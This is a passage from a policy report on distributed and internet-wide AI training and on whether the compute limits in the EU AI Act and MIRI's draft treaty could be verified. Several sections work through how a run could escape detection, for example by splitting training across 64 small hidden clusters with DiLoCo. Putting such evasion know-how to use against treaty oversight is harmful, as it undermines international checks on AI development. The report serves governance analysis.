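Later versions spread the traffic out. In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites exchange one part of the model at a time instead of sending it all in a single burst, and they keep training while the data travels. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one slow site delays them all.

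Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), removes that constraint. A central program collects whatever updates have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result without waiting for slower sites. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary account, Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

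Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with broken chips, not to train over long distances. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, training in eight groups kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The failures were simulated and the real runs used only around a thousand chips, so this is limited evidence about a frontier run. But a company might use Decoupled DiLoCo inside a single campus to cope with failures, so its use wouldn't show that a run was spread over several sites.

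The method also lets a run borrow spare chips for part of the day. Google tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model by varying the number of groups from 4 to 16 to simulate chips becoming free at night. Training took 62% of its normal time, while conventional training with the same extra chips took 80%. A company that did this with the chips that serve its users would be both spreading the run over several sites and sharing capacity at those sites, which would draw more power at night, when user demand is low.

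### Pretraining over the internet

The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that strangers trained together over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then uploaded a correction to the model, compressed to less than 1/146 of its full size. A program tested the corrections and chose up to 20, which every participant downloaded and used to update their copy of the model. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, with each participant limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

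The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 from Prime Intellect and Consilience from Nous Research. The FLOP figures are calculated with the usual rule, and the other figures come from Lidin and colleagues.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips contributing at once | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 82% |
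| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 160 B200s or more at full strength | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B is a technical achievement, but a small run by the standards of large companies. Meta's 16,384 H100s could have done the same computing in about 20 hours. The model scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but scored somewhat below it on several other tests. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Consilience scored 24% on MMLU, about what guessing would score on its four-choice questions.

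The 94.5% also leaves out part of the loss. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, but only 16.9 submissions went into the model, so nearly a third went unused. Some of this surplus was deliberate, because spare participants could replace those who left.

Copies that train apart also learn less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI calculates from published DiLoCo experiments that a developer using eight groups instead of one would need 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in groups multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much. That is a long extrapolation from small models, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* reports that the gap narrows as models grow.

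### Could volunteers reach the frontier?

When Epoch AI surveyed internet-wide pretraining in December 2025, the largest runs used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The largest active network, then training Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But the compute in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet-wide runs would catch up with frontier models in about five and a half years.

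Epoch AI concludes that internet-wide training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network of that speed could complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about half of what Llama 3.1 405B took. Bitcoin's network is a more generous comparison, since its equipment is worth roughly $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site of about a gigawatt. But Bitcoin attracts that investment by paying its participants.

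In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researcher Ege Erdil argues that the internet is too slow and unreliable for training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, though training one across several small data centres might work. Covenant-72B is consistent with his argument, because its participants had data-centre servers and the model was far from the frontier.

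A 10^25 FLOP run would be a big step up for such a network. It needs 3,200 H100s for 90 days, which would take 400 participants with eight chips each. With Epoch AI's efficiency penalty, it would take well over a thousand participants.

### Linking large campuses

A company that owns all the sites can avoid most of these problems by laying its own fibre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, therefore treats companies that join distant clusters separately from communities that train over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI also notes, in its work with EPRI, that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses.

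Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW run to test how far distributed training could go. It would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre ring would connect them. The run would take about 100 days and reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's total. Unlike DiLoCo, this design synchronises the sites after every batch, so the model would learn as well as it would at a single site.

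The calculation depends on the batch being very large. At 1.1 billion tokens, each batch takes nearly 5 seconds to process, even at 10 GW. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for synchronisation, which would lengthen the run by 5% at most. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, which leaves enough time to send the model's 72 trillion corrections at 6 petabits per second. That rate is about 12 million times the download speed that *Covenant-72B* assumed and 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

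Nobody has built anything like this. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power, and to spread runs over several sites mainly once the runs exceed about 10 GW. Long links add more points of failure, each site needs its own permits and workers, and a training method that requires more communication would work only on a single campus.

A run spread like this is hardly less visible to an outside observer than one at a single site. The smallest of the 23 sites would have 300 MW, more than Grok 3's entire cluster, and satellite images would very likely reveal it during construction. The company would also need permits to lay thousands of kilometres of fibre across several states, which would leave another trace. It would be harder to recognise that the sites were being used to train one model. An observer who calculated the largest possible run for each site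 separately would underestimate the actual run by a factor of about 20.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

The machines that generate attempts in RL can work independently. Prime Intellect used this in its 2025 project *INTELLECT-2*, keeping the chips that updated the model in one trusted cluster and letting volunteers around the world generate the attempts. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in the network. Volunteers did about 82% of the computing, and some of the work could run on consumer graphics cards.

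The model was QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, so the volunteers had to download 62 GB after each update. The download took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In the run with shorter answers, the cluster received the first attempts about 10 minutes after the download and had enough checked attempts for another update at 22 minutes. Each update also took the cluster about 22 minutes, so it could work on one batch while the volunteers prepared the next.

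On this schedule, the volunteers' copies of the model were normally two updates behind. Before the main run, Prime Intellect tested delays of up to four updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that it learned as well as it did with no delay.

The two main experiments ran within a two-week period. The model's scores on mathematics and coding tasks rose significantly, but it hadn't yet learned to keep its reasoning to a requested length. The project shows that RL can work over ordinary connections, though not that this is the best way. Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 H200s for INTELLECT-3, which was larger.

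Spreading RL in this way leaves a much smaller central site. If R1's 512 chips had been divided in the same proportion as INTELLECT-2's computing, the central cluster would have had about 93 of them and drawn around 160 kW. This is a rough estimate, and the central share of the chips would probably be even smaller, because the chips that generate attempts do less arithmetic per hour.

INTELLECT-2 also shows how much information a coordinator may have. Each volunteer's machine reported its hardware and internet address when it joined, then sent regular signals that it was still working. A shared ledger recorded what each one contributed. Prime Intellect planned to replace the central coordinator with a peer-to-peer system, which might leave no single organisation with the full list of machines.

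### What spreading changes and what it doesn't

Spreading a run over several sites reduces the power needed at each site but usually increases the total. The table applies Epoch AI's estimate of the DiLoCo penalty to a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. All figures are calculated.

| Sites | Total chips | Chips per site | Peak power per site | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 55 MW | 89 GWh |
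| 8 | 48,000 | 6,000 | 10 MW | 130 GWh |
| 64 | 72,000 | 1,100 | 1.9 MW | 200 GWh |

The penalty may be smaller than this, since *Decoupled DiLoCo* found almost no loss with eight groups. In that case, the eight sites would need about 7 MW each and no more chips in total than a single site. But nobody has published a run of this kind near 10^26 FLOP, and Covenant-72B was 200 times smaller. The 64-site row in particular goes far beyond the evidence.

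Each of the eight sites is 7 to 10 MW, so satellite images alone would probably not reveal any of them, although an analyst who already knew an address might recognise the site there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips more than data centres, partly because hidden sites may be hard to detect and partly because distributed training lets many sites train one model together. It warns that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so an international agreement might have to cover fairly small facilities.

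A developer needs at least 32,000 H100s for this run wherever it puts them, and the manufacturer's sales records are the same for one building as for eight. Buying through several companies, as volunteers do by default, splits the purchases across more records without changing the total. Spreading the run out doesn't reduce its electricity use either, though the power may come from several utilities that have no reason to compare their figures.

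Spreading a run over several sites also does little to reduce the number of people who know about it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their main ways to detect violations, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. They caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A company that uses eight campuses still needs researchers to design the run and engineers to keep it going, though technicians at each campus may know nothing about the model. When the sites have different owners, more people have to know. Lidin and colleagues found from a public blockchain that at least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B.

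A post-training run on rented chips involves far fewer people. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. R1's run used 512 chips for 12 days, well below that scale, so the only evidence of such a run might be a small team, a job log and a bill.

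## Do proposed compute limits fall where a breach could be seen?

The European Union already attaches legal duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The US non-profit MIRI has drafted an international agreement that would ban training starting at a tenth of that compute. The table converts both sets of limits into numbers of H100 chips, using the standard rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

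| Limit | Status | H100-hours | H100s for a 90-day run | Peak facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, extra duties for the developer | EU law | 6.9 million | 3,200 | 5.5 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP, ban on training | MIRI's draft | 690,000 | 320 | 550 kW |
| 10^23 FLOP, ban on post-training | MIRI's draft | 69,000 | 32 | 55 kW |
| 10^22 FLOP, advance approval and monitoring | MIRI's draft | 6,900 | 3 | 5.5 kW |

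Reinforcement learning (RL) would need four to eight times as many chips, because it uses them less efficiently. Even so, a run at any of MIRI's limits could fit in a plant of a few megawatts or less, too small to find from above. A run at the EU's limit would need a plant that an analyst might barely recognise if they already knew its address.

### The EU's 10^25 threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data counts towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold during post-training.

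The Commission relies on documents to enforce this, rather than on satellites or electricity meters. Developers have to record their training compute, and the Commission can demand the records and fine a company that supplies false ones. That should work reasonably well for companies that want to sell models in Europe, but it won't reveal a developer that trains a model in secret and never offers it there.

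Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties, as a rough test, if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the high-impact class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

Most post-training uses far less than a third of the compute used to pretrain the original model. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, so the threshold for a company modifying it would be 1.1 × 10^24. The post-training that turned V3 into R1 used about 3 to 5% of that amount. But Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 used more than five times the compute of its base model, if Cursor's 85% figure is a share of FLOP.

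Because the test is a ratio, it allows more compute when the original model is larger. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for its own RL on that model and stay below the threshold, although the training would draw 26 to 53 MW for 90 days. The Commission treats the one-third figure as indicative, so it could still decide that a modification that large makes the company a developer.

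### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the full text of a draft agreement meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

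The limit for post-training is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and applies to any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, and no government could recall them. A separate limit could at least prevent large changes to them.

Developers would have to declare in advance any run above 10^22 FLOP and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

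A limit on total FLOP is difficult to enforce on its own, because nobody can track the computation done on machines they don't know about. The draft would therefore also require any set of chips above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips form a set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three ordinary H100 servers in one building would count, and so would a network of volunteers like the one that trained Covenant-72B.

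Sixteen H100s draw about 27 kW, roughly as much as four electric car chargers. Newer chips reach the limit with even less power. A Rubin counts as 8.8 H100 equivalents, so two would exceed the limit while drawing about 5 kW.

### MIRI's 730-day check

MIRI checked its limits against each other by asking how long 16 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. The answer was 730 days, which would be "unprecedentedly long and might be detected". The calculation is:

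> Time = 10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

MIRI's calculation assumes that every chip runs at its full 16-bit peak for two years. At the standard rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the run would take nearly five years. Judging by Meta's and DeepSeek's runs, using 8-bit numbers would not shorten it much. Breaking the 10^24 ban with a lawful unmonitored cluster would therefore take even longer than MIRI calculated.

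The post-training ban is easier to break. At the standard rate, 10^23 FLOP takes 69,000 H100-hours, which 16 chips could supply in about 180 days, as long as Falcon-180B's pretraining took. In that time, they could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 240 billion tokens, slightly more than Prime Intellect used in its first fine-tuning stage for INTELLECT-3. Fully fine-tuning a model that size needs at least 1.12 TB of memory, and the 16 chips have 1.28 TB in total, so the job would only just fit.

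RL would take much longer on the same chips. At 5 to 10% of peak speed, 10^23 FLOP takes 280,000 to 560,000 H100-hours, or two to four years on 16 chips. R1's post-training would have taken more than a year on 16 chips, even if those chips had enough memory to train a model of its size. R1 stayed below the threshold for the post-training ban, but it exceeded 10^22 FLOP and used 512 chips, so under the draft DeepSeek would have needed inspectors' approval and a declared site.

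A determined violator could hide 64 sets of 16 H100s in separate buildings and train across them with DiLoCo, a method that lets sites synchronise only occasionally. With the efficiency penalty that Epoch AI calculated for 64 groups, the 1,024 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 64 days. The draft forbids this, but each building would draw only 27 kW. The run would need roughly twice the compute of Covenant-72B, so it wouldn't be a large step beyond training already done over the internet.

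### What lies between 16 chips and 10,000

MIRI acknowledges that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", which agrees with the evidence on satellite images, electricity meters and chip records.

Scher and colleagues think facilities above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites down to around 10,000 H100e. They don't test the second figure, and it's optimistic for detection from images alone, because 10,000 H100s draw about 17 MW and the public surveys miss sites several times that size. The same computing capacity in Rubin chips would draw less than 3 MW.

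A site of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in seven hours and 10^24 in three days. In 90 days it could complete 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the 10^24 threshold for the proposed ban. So even if intelligence services found every site above 10,000 H100e, the remaining sites could exceed MIRI's limits many times over.

Below that size, the draft relies on each government to search its own territory. A government can require owners to declare their clusters, demand sales records from chip distributors and question the technicians who build data centres. These powers are much stronger than an outside observer's. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be enough if the government is hiding the chips, the case a rival government would worry about most.

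### Why MIRI wants low limits anyway

MIRI considered setting the limits where monitoring would be easier, since 100,000 chips and a 10^26 FLOP run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a 10^24 FLOP run. It gave ease of monitoring little weight, mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

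Low limits also leave room for error. Someone who secretly trained a model with ten times the permitted compute would have used only 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. If the ban started at 10^26, a tenfold breach would produce a model trained with twice Grok 4's compute. The plant would be much easier to find, but missing it would have worse consequences.

This margin shrinks as training methods improve. MIRI cites research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run could match today's 10^25 FLOP run in just over two years. Scher and colleagues apply the same trend to the size at which clusters need monitoring. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues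 consider both impractical and wrong.

The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training. MIRI describes the remaining risk as a gamble. MIRI hopes that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins, and that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

A limit that people can break unobserved still creates distrust between governments. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. An agreement could collapse even if both governments are complying, because neither can prove it. The low limits are defensible as a safety margin, but almost all the work of detecting violations would fall to people on the ground.

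### What inspectors could add

Three studies of verification describe what governments could do with access to sites and staff. Wasil and colleagues list inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a developer, inspectors could interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access to the sites. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. Some rely on the chips or on devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

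Inspectors need a list to check against. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its monitored clusters, listing the chips' location, number and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. That rule addresses a weakness of remote location checks, which don't distinguish a smuggled chip from one that has failed.

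The register would show that R1's 512 chips existed, but not what they were doing. To learn that, inspectors would have to monitor the chips' use. *Article VII*, from a version of the draft on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists cameras, inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It also proposes that operators declare their workloads so that inspectors can rerun some of them.

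In a rerun, inspectors take a copy of the model from before the declared work, repeat that work on their own chips and compare the results. If the results match and the declared work accounts for all the operator's chip time, the operator had no capacity left for a secret run. RL would probably be harder to repeat than pretraining, because tiny rounding differences can change which token a model generates next, and every later token in that attempt may then differ.

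RL is also hard to tell from ordinary use, because most of the chips generate text as they would for users. Scher and colleagues would first check whether chips are serving users of existing models or training new ones. For RL, an inspector would have to use network traffic or job logs to find the chips that update the model.

The table applies these checks to a 512-chip RL run like R1's. The entries are judgements, and the last column describes checks for an agreement on AI compute.

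| Check | At a declared site | At a hidden site | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | Would find the chips but not the run | Only if a tip leads inspectors there | Feasible now, but no agreement grants access |
| Chip register | Would list the chips but not the run | Might show that chips are missing | Proposed |
| Power and network measurements | Possibly | No | Early research |
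| Declared workloads and reruns | Probably, if declarations cover all the chips | No | Proposed |
| Security features in the chips | Probably | Only if the owner can't disable them | Some location checks exist; usage checks are still in development |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | If someone knows and talks | If someone knows and talks | Proposed |

Governments have long experience with physical inspections. Scher and colleagues note that international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and that a US–Soviet arms treaty led to hundreds of site visits in its first few years. Technical checks are much less mature. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. Owners would then need more time to replace or modify their existing chips.

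These proposals also suit pretraining better than small post-training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on pretraining compute as a stand-in for broader safety rules, and Baker and colleagues cover only work on thousands of chips. Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a run of any size, but few people would know about a small team's run. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier AI research, which would at least make it possible to know whom to interview.

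### How much could stay hidden

Another plan accepts that some chips will escape inspection. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the US non-profit AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China share control of the chip supply and delay superintelligence until 2040. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving a competent US government unambiguous evidence. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, writes that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% missing, just above that range.

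If the world's chips total about 22 million H100e, as Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply for the end of 2025, these small percentages amount to 22,000 to 310,000 H100e. A hidden project with 22,000 H100e could reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, and one with 310,000 could reach nearly 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Either could easily break MIRI's limits.

Chip smuggling also gives some reason to doubt the range. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China, about 3% of the world's capacity, is more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. Smugglers didn't face joint inspections or a register of every large cluster, so an agreement should do better than export controls have. But smugglers also lacked the full government resources for hiding chips that the project's scenario assumes.

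The project is optimistic mainly because it expects a hidden effort to be too slow to matter. According to Alexander, the project calculated that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. The project hopes that by then researchers working openly would have learned how to make much more capable AI safe.

That argument depends on large amounts of compute remaining necessary. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably discover a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter would therefore restrict what researchers can publish, whereas the plan requires them to share their ideas openly. Another commenter replies, without citing a source, that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having more compute, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery.

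One member of the project replied that the plan includes substantial efforts to slow progress in algorithms, but that tighter limits on publication would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Secrecy might not protect the agreement anyway. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it on a small number of chips without the other finding out.

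Alexander concedes that training which now needs a city-sized data centre may later need only "academic-grade hardware". He writes that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other would then be impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

The evidence so far partly supports both sides. R1's reasoning training used a small cluster but depended on V3's much larger pretraining run, and Covenant-72B, trained from scratch, only roughly matched a 2023 model. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a result that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, long before 2040. But researchers measured that trend while developers were using more compute every year, and nobody knows how much of the decline would continue under a limit.
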